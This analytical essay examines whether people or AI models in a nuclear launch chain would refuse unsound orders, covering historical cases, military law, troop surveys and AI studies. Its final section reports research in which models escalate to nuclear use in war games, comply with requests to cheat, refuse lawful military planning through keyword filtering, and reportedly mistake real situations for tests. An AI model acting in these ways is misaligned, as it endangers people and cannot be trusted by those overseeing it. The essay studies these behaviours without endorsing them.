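Schlesinger's own account was narrower. He recalled telling the military that any White House order "that came in other than through me" should go to him, and that nobody should act on it. The OSD Historical Office's *Two Presidents, Three Secretaries of Defense*, a chapter of the Pentagon's official history, quotes this and his explanation that he wanted to protect the integrity of the chain of command. His words don't mention nuclear weapons and concern orders that bypassed him more than the president's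 state of mind. But a president can give a launch order directly to a command center, so the instruction could have delayed a valid order as well as an improper one.

Schlesinger may never have given the order. According to Time, The New York Times reported within weeks of Nixon's resignation that Schlesinger and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs had kept "unusually close control over lines of command". President Ford then learned that such reports came from Schlesinger himself, who had spoken to journalists at a lunch. Ford called his conduct "inexcusable" because it implied that the armed forces might have joined in something illegal.

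In History News Network's *The Fast One James Schlesinger Pulled on the Media*, a historian who interviewed senior officers in the 1980s rejects the story altogether, having found no document or official to support it. The messages sent to commanders on August 8 and 9 called for vigilance and expressed loyalty to the new president, but did not mention intercepting orders. An oral instruction to a few generals might have left no written record. Another chapter by the OSD Historical Office states as fact that Schlesinger ensured Nixon gave the military no improper orders, but the only public evidence is still Schlesinger's word. Since nobody has shown that Nixon planned such an order, the instruction probably changed nothing.

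General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs in Donald Trump's last months in office, reportedly had Schlesinger in mind. The Japan Times (2021) summarizes *Peril*, a book by the journalists Bob Woodward and Robert Costa. Alarmed by Trump's behavior, Milley told senior officers to "do the process" of consulting him first if they received an order to attack. He had each of them agree aloud and reportedly considered this an oath.

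Milley described something more routine to the Senate. In his statement, reproduced in Rev's *Gen. Mark Milley Testimony on Calls with China Transcript* (2021), he said that House Speaker Nancy Pelosi called him on January 8, 2021, two days after the attack on the Capitol, to ask about Trump's ability to launch nuclear weapons. Milley told her that the president had the authority but did not launch them alone, and that he himself was not qualified to judge Trump's mental health. He then went over the procedures with key members of his staff and told the acting defense secretary about Pelosi's call. He denied trying to change the process or put himself in the chain of command.

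Milley held a meeting, but it remains unclear whether he reminded people of the existing procedure or added a condition to it. In *Did Gen. Mark Milley overstep on nuclear launch meeting, call to China?* (Greenberg and Jacobson, 2021), Feaver said that an order following normal protocol would come through Milley, and that officers should investigate one that did not. But Lindsay Cohn of the Naval War College pointed out that the president has no legal duty to consult the chairman. If officers had insisted on that consultation during a real attack, they might have delayed a justified order.

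Milley also called his Chinese counterpart, General Li Zuocheng, on October 30, 2020, and January 8, 2021. Critics took the calls as further evidence that he distrusted Trump. According to DW's *US General defends calls with Chinese military* (2021), *Peril* claimed that Milley had promised to warn China if he received an order to attack it. Milley testified that intelligence showed the Chinese feared an American attack, that he was certain Trump intended none, and that he had coordinated both calls with the defense secretary's office. Eight people sat in on the first call and eleven on the second. If his account is right, he was trying to settle China's doubts about Trump's intentions rather than acting on doubts of his own. Trump gave no launch order, so nobody found out what the officers would have done.

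### Where doubt has had force

The cases differ most in what people doubted, and the evidence is strongest for doubts about warnings.

| Case | What people doubted | Had a national leader ordered a launch? | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| US false alarms, 1979–1980 | The warning | No | Strong; declassified records |
| Petrov, 1983 | The warning | No | Good on his actions; experts dispute their effect |
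| B-59, 1962 | Whether the captain had grounds to fire | No | Several recollections that conflict on details |
| Okinawa, 1962 | Whether the order was genuine | No | One witness, whom colleagues contradict |
| Laird, 1969 | The wisdom of a nuclear alert | No, only an alert | Press account citing Sagan |
| Schlesinger, 1974 | The president's fitness and orders outside normal channels | No | Mainly Schlesinger's own statements |
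| Milley, 2021 | The president's fitness, according to *Peril* | No | Meeting confirmed; its purpose disputed |

Major Harold Hering lost his Air Force career in the 1970s after asking how a missile officer could know that a launch order came from a sane president, but he asked during training, when he had no real launch order to carry out. Harry Truman is the only national leader who has approved nuclear attacks, and bomber crews carried out both of them in August 1945.

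Doubt worked best on warnings. The officers at NORAD could compare the computer's display with the sensors, and each minute without confirmation made a real attack less likely. They also risked little by speaking up, since their superiors wanted to know whether the warning was true. But a missile crew with an authenticated order has no sensors to check it against and is under pressure to act within minutes.

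Arkhipov's position was unusually helpful in the same way. He was next to Savitsky, who wanted to fire, had comparable standing to him, and could see the evidence himself. If Savitsky had been alone, or if the order had come from Moscow, Arkhipov could not have settled the matter by pointing at a signal lamp.

The record therefore contains some evidence that people protect leaders from bad information, but little that crews at the end of the chain protect the world from reckless leaders. Laird, the one official here known to have resisted a president's nuclear order, did not succeed.

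### Which doubts become known

Even at the warning posts, the evidence for human judgment is weaker than it looks. Every warning of a nuclear missile attack since 1945 has been false, so an analyst who dismissed all of them without looking would have a perfect record. Suppose two analysts each face 20 false alarms. One always answers "false" and is right 20 times. The other studies the data and wrongly confirms one alarm, but would recognize nearly any real attack. The first analyst has the better record but would miss a real attack.

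Petrov sensibly reasoned that a real attack would involve hundreds of missiles, but an enemy who knew that Soviet officers expected this could have started with a handful. If a small first salvo had been real and aimed at the Soviet command system, the same reasoning would have left the leadership several fewer minutes to respond, and people might now remember Petrov as the officer who ignored a warning.

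Hesitation of this kind has never ruined a justified response because there has been no nuclear attack to answer. If hesitation ever did ruin one, much of the evidence might be destroyed with the command posts, and survivors would have trouble telling a refusal from a radio failure. The record therefore includes the disasters that doubt may have averted, which are retold in books and films, but not the losses it could cause.

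The way these stories reached the public adds to the imbalance. B-59 became famous after a 2002 conference in Havana, where Thomas Blanton, director of the National Security Archive, offered reporters a "sound bite" that Arkhipov had saved the world, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *Papers*. That claim is easier to remember than a blocked stairway and three conflicting recollections. Schlesinger supplied the story of his own vigilance, and Bordne hoped to publish a memoir.

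Secrecy can also hide cases in which doubt helped. The Soviet submarine commanders kept the B-59 incident quiet for decades, and their draft report to Moscow left it out. Savranskaya (2005), in *New sources on the role of Soviet submarines*, concludes that conditions at sea might have led commanders to consider using nuclear weapons more than once. Other officers may have talked a colleague out of something terrible and never mentioned it. A refused order from a president or general secretary would be harder to conceal because many people would have handled it, but classified archives could still hold a record of one.

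Subordinates' independent judgment has also made crises worse, which people who cite Arkhipov seldom mention. On October 27, 1962, the same day Arkhipov calmed Savitsky, the commander of a Soviet anti-aircraft battery in Cuba panicked, disobeyed his superiors and shot down an American U-2 reconnaissance plane, killing the pilot.

We can't estimate from this evidence how often subordinates would stop an unsound launch order, because the public record contains no such orders. We also don't know how often they would stop a justified order to retaliate, because no country has suffered a nuclear attack while it had nuclear weapons.

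## Whether people would refuse a valid launch order

In 1973 Major Harold Hering, an Air Force pilot who had flown rescue missions in Vietnam, began training as a Minuteman launch officer. He told Radiolab (2017) that the Air Force was moving pilots his age to desk jobs and he wanted to stay on the front line. During the course he asked how a missile crew could know that an order to turn its keys was lawful and came from a sane president. According to Slate's *An Unsung Hero of the Nuclear Age* (2011), the Air Force pulled him out of the class and held that the answer was beyond his "need to know". Hering replied, "I do have a need to know, because I am a human being". After two years of appeals, he had to leave the service.

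Hering never refused an order and did not plan to. He told his appeal board that his oath bound him to carry out only lawful orders, so he needed a way to recognize one. His case is therefore weak evidence about whether crews would obey. It is better evidence of how the Air Force chose them, since the officers it put in launch centers either didn't have his question or didn't raise it.

### What authentication proves

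A valid code shows that an order came from someone with the president's credentials. The code would still match if the president were drunk, had believed a faulty radar report or had picked an illegal target. Better cryptography can't resolve Hering's question, which was about the president's judgment.

A government could answer him by sending the crews the reasons for a strike and a description of the target, or by asking them to trust that someone higher up had checked both. The United States does the second. General Kehler, who led Strategic Command from 2011 to 2013, said at a November 2017 hearing that resolving legal doubts on behalf of the crews had been his job (Senate Foreign Relations Committee, *Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, 2019).

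### The duty to disobey

Members of the US military must obey lawful orders, and a court can punish them for carrying out a clearly unlawful one. Colangelo (2018), in *The Duty to Disobey Illegal Nuclear Strike Orders*, traces the duty to disobey such orders to the Nuremberg trials of Nazi leaders. Under the tribunal's charter, a superior's order did not free a defendant from responsibility, though it could reduce the punishment.

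The threshold for refusing an order is high. The order must be "manifestly unlawful", meaning that a reasonable person would see the illegality on its face. The Pentagon's law of war manual gives the examples of firing on shipwrecked sailors and killing defenseless captives. An order whose legality is debatable does not qualify, because an army could not function if its soldiers refused orders over every legal doubt.

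Colangelo argues that an order to use nuclear weapons near civilians would most likely be manifestly illegal if conventional weapons could achieve the same or a similar military objective. He points to the blast and heat of nuclear weapons, to radiation that harms survivors for life, and to the near impossibility of sending help into the ruins. He doesn't argue that every use of nuclear weapons is illegal. The International Court of Justice declined to rule that in 1996, and left open the case of a state whose survival is at stake. A small weapon used against warships at sea might also be lawful.

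He makes an exception for belligerent reprisals, which are otherwise unlawful acts that a state commits in response to an enemy's unlawful attack. A nuclear reprisal against a nuclear attack might still break the law, but the people who carried it out could have a defense. The duty to disobey therefore applies much more clearly to a first strike than to retaliation.

Even for a first strike, Colangelo's test is hard to reconcile with the legal threshold. He accepts that an order is not manifestly unlawful if a soldier needs to weigh the situation to see what is wrong with it. But to tell whether conventional bombs would destroy a buried command post next to a town, an officer has to weigh the depth of the bunker, the bombs available and the quality of the intelligence. An order to burn a city out of spite would clearly meet the threshold, but an order to destroy a missile base on the edge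 of the same city might not, even if it killed a similar number of people.

The Constitution adds another uncertainty. Brian McKeon, a former acting under secretary of defense, told the senators that a president would need authorization from Congress to start a war with a country such as North Korea, unless an attack was under way or imminent. Feaver suggested that old United Nations resolutions from the Korean War might already supply some legal basis. When Senator Todd Young asked earlier in the hearing what standard an officer should use to decide whether a strike was necessary and proportionate, neither McKeon nor Kehler could name one.

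### What the generals promised

Kehler told the committee that the military must refuse an illegal order even if it comes from the president. If he had doubted that an order was legal, he would have said, "I have a question about this," and then, "I am not ready to proceed." When Senator Ron Johnson asked what would happen next, Kehler answered, "I do not know exactly."

Four days later General John Hyten, who then led Strategic Command, took up the same question at the Halifax International Security Forum (2017). He said that handling an illegal order was "not that complicated." He would tell the president that the order was illegal, the president would ask what would be legal, and the military would come up with other options.

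Hyten was describing a negotiation with a president who takes advice. McKeon thought a president who rejected advice would probably call the secretary of defense and tell him to order the commander to proceed. If the commander still resisted, McKeon said, "you either get a new Secretary of Defense or get a new commander", and the country would have a constitutional crisis. Refusal at the top would therefore delay the strike rather than prevent it. A delay could be enough if the president was acting in a rage, but this assumes that the president consults the commander before giving the order, and Blair pointed out that a launch order can reach Strategic Command and the crews at the same moment.

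The promises also cover only illegal orders. The full headline of The Intercept's *U.S. Generals Might Stop Trump From an Illegal Nuclear Strike* (2017) includes the question of who would save people from a legal one. If a president lawfully ordered retaliation in response to a false alarm, no officer would have a duty to refuse, and the only protection would be someone like Petrov who had questioned the warning earlier.

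If the military wakes the president to report an attack, Feaver expected the system to carry out whatever the president decided. If the president wakes the military and demands a strike, many people have to cooperate, and Feaver expected them to ask questions that would slow the process down.

Kurtz (2024), who directs a department of nuclear studies at an Air Force base, is more confident. In *Worried about POTUS Nuclear Weapons Authorization*, he argues that training, screening and the services' core values would lead officers to stop an illegal strike, and he finds "zero evidence" that they would go along with one. But no president is known to have ordered one since officers began to receive this training, so there is no evidence that they would refuse either. Kurtz also cites senior officials who resigned under President Trump, including Defense Secretary James Mattis. Their resignations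 show that some officials will give up a post on principle, but an official who resigned over a launch order would leave the decision to a successor who might comply.

### Which posts know enough to judge

Legal responsibility depends on knowledge. Colangelo argues that a submariner who receives only coordinates should not be liable for a war crime, because he cannot know what the missile will hit or why. People higher in the launch chain know more.

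| Post | Knows the target? | Knows why the president wants a strike? | Time to object |
|---|---|---|---|
| War planners and their lawyers | Yes | No, since they work in advance | Months or years |
| Secretary of defense and commander of Strategic Command | Yes | Yes, if the president consults them | Minutes during an attack, longer otherwise |
| Officers who authenticate and send the order | They know the chosen option | Perhaps, from what they hear on the call | A minute or two |
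| Launch crews | Usually not | No | Minutes |

Kehler told the senators that when he served in a launch center early in his career, he had "no way to know" whether his targets were legal. McKeon said the system was designed to spare a 23-year-old lieutenant that decision and leave it to four-star officers and the secretary of defense.

A crew receives the same kind of message whether a launch order is justified or unsound, so it can hardly refuse unsound orders more often than justified ones. It may have a few clues, such as whether a crisis is under way, but otherwise any reluctance that stopped a reckless strike would also stop a justified one. Only people who can tell the difference can refuse most unsound orders and still carry out most justified ones.

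Colangelo wants to give the crews more information. He calls withholding it an "abdication of duty", though he concedes that secrecy and practical limits may be obstacles. Hering agreed, writing in a 2017 email to Colangelo that deterrence would be more credible if launch officers could settle their doubts before an order came.

Others fear what crews would do with the information. Senator Marco Rubio warned at the hearing against "bunker lawyers" who would disobey any order they disagreed with. Kehler said that conflicting signals could confuse or paralyze the crews at a critical moment. Military practice is consistent with their view, since officers presume, as Feaver explained, that an order from the proper authority is legal.

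### What troops say they would do

Surveys are the only source of figures on how service members might respond. Carpenter and Santoso (2025) polled 818 active-duty troops between June 13 and June 30, 2025, for *4 in 5 US troops surveyed understand duty to disobey illegal orders*. Only 9 percent said they would "obey any order", 9 percent didn't know and 2 percent had no comment. The remaining 80 percent are the "4 in 5" in the title.

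Far fewer were ready to refuse a particular order. When researchers began by asking troops about dropping a nuclear bomb on a civilian city, 69 percent said they would obey. Among troops who first had to think and write about the duty to disobey unlawful orders, 56 percent said they would obey.

Carpenter and Santoso call these results preliminary and do not give the size of either group. If they split the sample evenly, the 13-point difference would have a margin of error of about 7 points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain it. Perhaps more important, over half of the troops who had just considered their duty to refuse unlawful orders still said they would bomb the city.

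A second survey from the same university found less obedience. UMass Amherst's *As Iran Crisis Unfolded, Military-Trained Americans’ Support of President’s Sole Authority* describes a poll of 750 veterans and active-duty personnel from June 9 to June 23, 2025. Asked about taking part in a nuclear attack on a civilian city, 44 percent said they would comply, 42 percent said they would refuse, and 14 percent chose "other". That third answer could explain much of the gap between the two surveys, since 51 percent of the remaining respondents said they would comply. Including veterans, who no longer have to follow orders, may also have lowered the figure.

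Some who chose "other" wrote that their answer would depend on whether an enemy had used nuclear weapons first or whether they trusted the president's motives. These are sensible grounds for judging whether an order is justified, but a launch crew would have trouble checking either.

The same poll asked who should be able to order a launch. Thirty-two percent wanted the president to keep sole authority, 47 percent would allow nuclear use only in "limited and extreme circumstances", and 21 percent would never allow it. Israel and then the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites while the survey was running, and support for sole authority fell by 10 points over the survey's three phases. The fall may be real, but if the phases were about equal in size, 10 points is roughly the smallest change that would be distinguishable from chance in a sample of 750.

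People who think an attack should be illegal may still obey an order to carry it out. In an earlier UMass Amherst survey, from 2024, 83 percent of people with military training said that another nuclear strike on a populated civilian area should never be legal. If 83 percent of a group held that view and 44 percent would comply with an order to bomb a city, at least 27 percent would have to do both. The two surveys questioned different people, so the overlap is only suggestive, but the figures are hard to reconcile unless many troops would carry out an attack they think the law should forbid.

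### The dispute over illegal orders

On November 18, 2025, six members of Congress released a video urging members of the military and the intelligence agencies to disobey illegal orders. President Trump accused them of sedition, and the Pentagon opened an investigation into one of them, Senator Mark Kelly, a retired Navy captain. The video's main message was close to what Kehler and Hyten had said publicly eight years earlier, though the video was not specifically about nuclear weapons.

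Maurer (2026), in *Congress Must Define ‘Unlawful Order’ Under Military Law*, argues that the law is part of the problem because, without a clear definition, commanders risk giving unlawful orders and troops risk obeying them. A soldier who guesses wrong can face a court-martial for disobeying a lawful order or for obeying an unlawful one.

The dispute could have made troops more or less willing to refuse an illegal order. It reminded them of their duty, and in Carpenter and Santoso's survey, a reminder that shooting civilians breaks international law raised willingness to disobey an order to do so by 8 points. But it also showed them that the president might treat such a reminder as disloyal. Both 2025 surveys took place months before the video, so they can't show which effect was stronger.

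### From intention to behavior

Charli Carpenter, who directs the research group behind these surveys, is cautious about what they predict. She writes that whether troops would disobey "when push comes to shove" is "a murkier question" (quoted in UMass Amherst's *Carpenter Pens Column on Unlawful Orders*).

Real launch crews would probably refuse less often than the surveys suggest. The respondents came from the military at large, whereas the Air Force screens missile crews and drills them to act quickly. The question also told respondents that they would be bombing a civilian city, which a crew would probably not know. A few minutes of reflection moved the answers by 13 points, but a crew member who receives a launch order has almost no time to reflect, with a checklist to follow and the other officer waiting.

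Disobedience also spreads more easily among people who can see each other. Carpenter and Santoso cite the criminologist Eva Whitehead, who studied actual refusals and found that troops find it easier to disobey when others do. The crews of a missile squadron sit in separate underground centers, where an officer who hesitated might have only one colleague to talk to.

Even someone who only asks a question can face a heavy social penalty. Decades after his dismissal, Hering told Slate that he had thought his actions were proper "but felt shame". He also said he would ask again.

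The way leaders describe a strike would matter too. *When Our Minds Go Nuclear* reports experiments from 2024 in which 2,957 American adults read about an imagined ground war with Iran. They could continue the war, which the United States was expected to win, or end it sooner with a nuclear strike that would kill 100,000 or 2 million Iranian civilians. People opposed to nuclear weapons were more accepting of a strike when it would save more American soldiers. Some who were appalled by the smaller strike came to support it as a "lesser evil" when they saw it beside the larger one.

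These people were civilians choosing a policy, not deciding whether to obey. But the conversation Hyten promised to have with the president would involve a similar comparison. A commander who had just talked the president out of destroying a capital might find it harder to object to a smaller nuclear strike, even one he would have resisted if the president had asked for it first. The officers who know the most would therefore be the most exposed to this effect.

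Senior officers are likely to be more willing to object than the average soldier. McKeon recalled a commander who foresaw a doubtful order, unrelated to nuclear weapons, and began asking Pentagon lawyers about it months in advance. "Four-star generals are not shrinking violets," he said. But that commander had months to raise the issue, and the president had not yet given the order.

The chance that refusals would stop a launch depends heavily on the gap between intention and behavior. Suppose that officers decide independently and that one refusal is enough to withhold a crew's vote. If each officer refused 44 percent of the time, as the more reflective group's answers would allow, a squadron that needed two votes out of five would fail to launch half the time. At the 31 percent implied by the other group's answers, it would fail 22 percent of the time. If only 5 percent of officers refused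 in practice, it would fail less than once in 2,000 attempts. The public evidence does not rule out a refusal rate as low as 5 percent, and the higher rates would apply to justified orders as well.

The evidence therefore supports only a ranking of when people are likely to stop an unsound order, not a percentage for how often they would. Refusal is most likely if a president, with no attack under way, demands a strike on a city and has to go through senior commanders who know the target. It is least likely if sensors report an attack and a crew receives a valid order to retaliate, even if the report is false. Even in the first case, the refusal might last only until the president found a commander willing to obey.

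## How current AI models handle nuclear choices and improper orders

Some experiments test what an AI model chooses when it plays or advises a national leader, and others test whether it refuses improper instructions. These questions are easy to confuse. A model that fires nuclear weapons in a war game has made its own decision, which doesn't show whether it would carry out someone else's. A model that always advised restraint might still pass on every launch order it received.

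Refusal matters most in the posts that transmit and execute orders. A model's own choices matter elsewhere in the launch chain, because a model that briefed the president could steer the decision, and one that acted on standing instructions would have to judge the situation alone.

### Models as national leaders

In 2024, Rivera and colleagues found that several models tended to escalate in simple war games, and Lamparth and colleagues found that models were significantly more aggressive than national-security experts in a simulated US-China crisis. Payne's *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) used longer games in which models could bluff and remember how their opponents had behaved.

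The players were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. In each game, two players led fictional nuclear powers that loosely resembled the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each pair of models met six times and each model played itself once, for 21 games and 329 turns in total. On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. Both sides moved at the same time. The 30 available actions ranged from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities.

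Each model played 14 sides, counting both sides of the game against itself. The table shows how often it reached each level.

| Model | Limited nuclear strike or higher | Threat against major cities or higher | All-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 36% | 14% |

At least one side reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in 95 percent of the games. That figure may slightly overstate actual nuclear use, because Payne's scale ranks a threat to destroy cities above a limited strike, so a model that only made the threat would also count.

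All-out war broke out three times, but only Gemini chose it, once, by the fourth turn of a scenario that warned of an imminent enemy first strike. The other two cases came from GPT-5.2, which had chosen a campaign of tactical strikes in one game and a final warning in the other, before a rule that simulates accidents raised both actions to all-out war. Gemini's one deliberate choice in 14 games is consistent with a true rate anywhere from well under 1 percent to about a third, so these games can't show which model is most likely to start an all-out war.

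GPT-5.2 escalated far more often in games with deadlines. Without a deadline, it reached the level of a limited nuclear strike once in six attempts and lost all four of its games against other models. With a deadline, it reached that level in all eight games and won six. Anyone who had tested it only without deadlines would have judged it restrained. But the games with deadlines also had different storylines, and Payne acknowledges that the design cannot fully separate the two effects.

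After a nuclear move, the opponent de-escalated only 25 percent of the time. Two copies of Claude reached nuclear use by the fourth turn, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played all 40 turns of another scenario without going beyond nuclear signaling. If opposing leaders both took advice from AI models, the outcome might therefore depend on which models they used.

Eight of the 30 actions were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to surrender, and no model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The mildest action any model took was to return all forces to their starting positions, which made up about 7 percent of choices. Payne calls this "remarkable, puzzling, and somewhat alarming" and suggests that training may have taught the models to escalate but not to give in.

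The rules of the game explain at least part of it. The side that took the more aggressive action gained territory in proportion to how much more aggressive it was, and a side that gained enough territory won. Players also read in the scenarios that they would lose their allies if they backed down, or that the side that hesitated faced "total annihilation". A player trying to win had little reason to concede anything. Payne did not run the same games with human players, so nobody knows how often people would have conceded under these rules.

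### Models as advisers

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) tested eight models without an opponent or a contest for territory. They wrote 151 scenarios, half about escalation and the rest about arms control and the spread of nuclear weapons, and told the models to act as advisers and recommend one of the listed options. They turned the scenarios into 9,514 prompts by changing which country faced the decision and adding sentences to some versions. Each model answered every prompt five times, for a total of about 380,000 responses.

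In one scenario, China has destroyed half of the US nuclear arsenal with conventional strikes. The options range from no action to a nuclear first strike. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended threatening to use nuclear weapons if the attacks continued, and rejected a first strike as "extreme and disproportionate".

Across the escalation scenarios, the share of answers recommending a nuclear threat or nuclear use ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for Zhipu AI's GLM-4.7. Nearly all of these answers recommended only a threat. Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended nuclear use. Gemini recommended it most often, in 1.9 percent of its answers, but was also the most likely to recommend no escalation at all.

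Both studies tested GPT-5.2. It reached the level of a limited nuclear strike in nine of 14 attempts at Payne's game, but in the study by Jensen and colleagues it recommended nuclear use in fewer than one in 10,000 of its answers about escalation. The two figures are not directly comparable because a game gives a model many turns in which to escalate, but that alone is unlikely to explain such a large gap. The model seems to behave very differently when it is trying to win than when it is answering a single question.

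Restraint on one subject didn't carry over to others either. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it advised against joining arms-control agreements more often than five of the other seven models did.

The models were also inconsistent. Jensen and colleagues shuffled the order of the options each time they repeated a question, and all five answers agreed on only 43 percent of the escalation prompts. Agreement ranged from 25 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2 to 72 percent for Gemini. On 24 percent of the prompts, a model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear one in others. If a president consulted such a model, whether it recommended a nuclear option would depend partly on chance. The researchers ran the models at a setting that allows some randomness. A stricter setting would make the answers more repeatable but not better, since the model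 would just give one of its possible answers every time.

Some changes to the question shifted the models' advice in ways that might be reasonable. On average, the models recommended a nuclear option 31 percent of the time when North Korea faced the decision and 10 percent of the time when the United States did. Jensen and colleagues don't call this bias, because countries differ in how readily they threaten nuclear use and some models cited those policies. Three models recommended a nuclear option significantly more often, by up to 8 percentage points, when added sentences described a threat to the country's survival and raised the idea of a strategic nuclear strike. A human adviser might also respond to such a threat.

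Jensen and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which Touchent told models to do their reasoning in Japanese rather than English, and some of them became much less likely to advise a nuclear strike. The facts of the crisis are the same in both languages, so something other than the facts must be affecting the advice. An official who switched a system's working language for convenience might change its advice on nuclear war without knowing it.

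The models refused only six times in about 380,000 responses. In one of the six, GLM declined to advise Russia on whether to join a treaty banning nuclear tests, a low-risk question. The low number is not evidence of obedience, because the escalation scenarios always included the option of not escalating. A model that objected to a strike could recommend restraint and had no need to refuse, whereas a launch crew isn't given milder alternatives to choose from.

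### Models that receive improper instructions

The clearest comparison between models and people comes from research on cheating for money. *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) reports 13 experiments, many of them using a game in which participants see ten die rolls and earn more by reporting higher numbers. In one experiment, 390 participants wrote instructions for an agent who would report the rolls for them, and the researchers gave these instructions to both other people and AI models. The human agents earned a bonus for reporting what the participant wanted, so refusing to cheat cost them money.

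People complied with 42 percent of instructions to cheat as much as possible, and OpenAI's GPT-4 with 93 percent, according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's press release on the research, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior*. In another task, participants had to declare their earnings and pay a 35 percent tax, which went to the Red Cross. People complied with 26 percent of requests to declare nothing, and GPT-4 with 61 percent. Both followed honest instructions over 96 percent of the time.

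The researchers repeated the test with more models in January 2025. In the die-roll game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet each complied with 98 percent of the requests to cheat fully, and Meta's Llama 3.3 complied with 79 percent. Across both tasks, compliance ranged from 58 to 98 percent.

Köbis and colleagues also tried to stop the cheating with three warnings: a general reminder about honesty, a statement that misreporting the rolls is dishonest, and an outright ban on misreporting them. They put each one either in the background instructions a company gives a model or at the end of the user's request. The warnings reduced cheating overall but usually did not end it. In the die-roll game, GPT-4 mostly stopped cheating with any of the warnings, but the three newer models mostly continued unless the user's request ended with the outright ban.

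That result would be hard to apply to a launch chain. Someone would have to foresee each kind of improper order and ban it in specific terms. The ban would also work best inside the principal's own message, and a president determined to order an unlawful strike would be unlikely to include one.

The experiments also found that people were less honest when they delegated to a machine. When participants reported the die rolls themselves, 95 percent were honest. When they instead set a machine's goal on a dial between accuracy and profit, which let them get it to cheat without telling it to, only 12 to 16 percent chose full accuracy. A leader might likewise find it easier to tell an AI system to end a threat than to tell an officer to destroy a city. Subordinates that accept vague goals might therefore receive more unsound orders as well as carry out more of them.

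The sums of money were small, and the models date from 2023 and 2024. The human agents were also ordinary Americans recruited online, with no military training and no duty to obey. They carried out only 42 percent of the requests to cheat at dice, while over half of the active-duty troops in the 2025 survey said they would obey an order to bomb a city. The survey measured intentions rather than behavior, but the gap between soldiers and machines may be much smaller than the gap this study found between online participants and machines.

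### Military requests

Models refuse much more often when the request is plainly a war crime. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment in which Mavi, Găitan and Coronado gave eight models 322 requests for help violating the laws of war, for example by targeting civilians or using prohibited weapons. Most of the models refused over 90 percent of the requests, and the best refused over 98 percent.

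Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o were among the best at refusing, but they were also among the models that complied with 98 percent of the requests to cheat at dice. Their developers had presumably trained them to refuse requests about killing civilians but not requests about misreporting a die roll. If so, a high refusal rate shows that a model recognizes certain kinds of request, and the model may not refuse an improper order of an unfamiliar kind.

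*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested less obvious cases by asking nine models to recommend a course of action in 136 scenarios based on real fighting since 1945, with complications such as human shields and protected buildings. GPT-5.4 Pro refused to answer 18.4 percent of the scenarios and Claude Opus 4.6 refused 8.1 percent, yet Claude's recommendations complied with the law more often (92.0 percent, compared with 88.5 percent for GPT). All three commercial models refused the scenarios connected to the Arab-Israeli conflict, but no model refused any set in the former Soviet Union, which involved similar violence. Li and colleagues conclude that refusals reflect developers' priorities and simple keyword filters more than legal judgment.

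Every scenario could have been answered lawfully, so these refusals resemble an officer's refusal to plan a legitimate operation. When the models recommended something unlawful, it seemed to be mainly because they had missed the legal problem. Models that identified more of the legal constraints broke fewer of them.

Three small models that could run on a laptop did far worse, respecting the law in only 31 to 39 percent of cases. Compressing them further to save memory cut that to between 7.5 and 14.5 percent. A launch post with no connection to outside networks might have to rely on such a model unless the government installed large computers there. One weakness of the scores is that the three AI models that graded the answers were among the nine tested, so they graded some of their own work.

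In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War*, Drinkall (2025) let models select targets over several turns of a simulated conflict and measured how often they attacked civilian sites or sites with both civilian and military uses. The results were "concerning and unpredictable" and differed between models. As in Li and colleagues' scenarios, the models chose their own actions, and nobody ordered them to break the law.

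Taken together, the studies give very different refusal rates.

| Study | What the models had to do | How often they declined |
|---|---|---|
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend an option on a nuclear question | 6 times in about 380,000 |
| Li and colleagues | Plan an action in a realistic battle | 0.7% to 18.4%, depending on the model |
| Köbis and colleagues | Cheat as much as possible for money | 2% to 42%, depending on the model and task |
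| Mavi and colleagues | Help to violate the laws of war | Over 90% for most models |

The figure for cheating includes cases in which a model cheated less than the request demanded.

No published test appears to cover the case that matters most here, in which a model at a subordinate post receives an authenticated order to launch nuclear weapons and has some reason to think the order is unsound. Governments may have run such tests in secret. It is therefore not publicly known how often a model would refuse a proper launch order or an improper one.

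The existing studies offer only a rough guess at how a model would handle a real launch order. The prompts in Mavi and colleagues' experiment described the crime openly. An American launch order doesn't identify who will die, so a model in a launch center would have as little basis for objecting as a human crew. Only a model higher up the chain of command could recognize a plainly unlawful strike.

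### What games and questionnaires can show

Comparisons within a single study are the most reliable part of this evidence. When Jensen and colleagues changed only the country in a scenario and the answers shifted over many repetitions, the change of country almost certainly caused the shift. The overall rates are harder to interpret because nobody has given the same 151 scenarios to human officials. A model that recommends a nuclear threat in 23 percent of its answers may be more or less aggressive than a real national security council.

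Multiple-choice questions may also force models into answers they would not otherwise give. To check this, Jensen and colleagues repeated some questions with the added option "None of the above". The models chose it in 12 of 64 escalation answers and more often on other subjects. When they did, they usually proposed something close to one of the original options, often with conditions attached. The format therefore seems to distort the results only moderately, but it leaves out much of what a real adviser does, such as asking for more information or consulting allies.

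Role-play has a different problem, because a model may treat the scenario as a game. Payne gave the models fictional countries, a territory score and a way to win, so they could reasonably have played to win. The same model might be more careful if it believed the weapons were real, but it might also mistake a real situation for a simulation, as Claude Mythos 5 apparently did. A model's behavior in a test, whether good or reckless, therefore doesn't reliably predict how it would behave in a real situation.

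Payne collected about 780,000 words of the models' written reasoning and found signs that it guided their choices, but also signs that it sometimes didn't. In the games without deadlines, GPT-5.2 often wrote, correctly, that its opponent was exploiting its restraint, and then continued as before.

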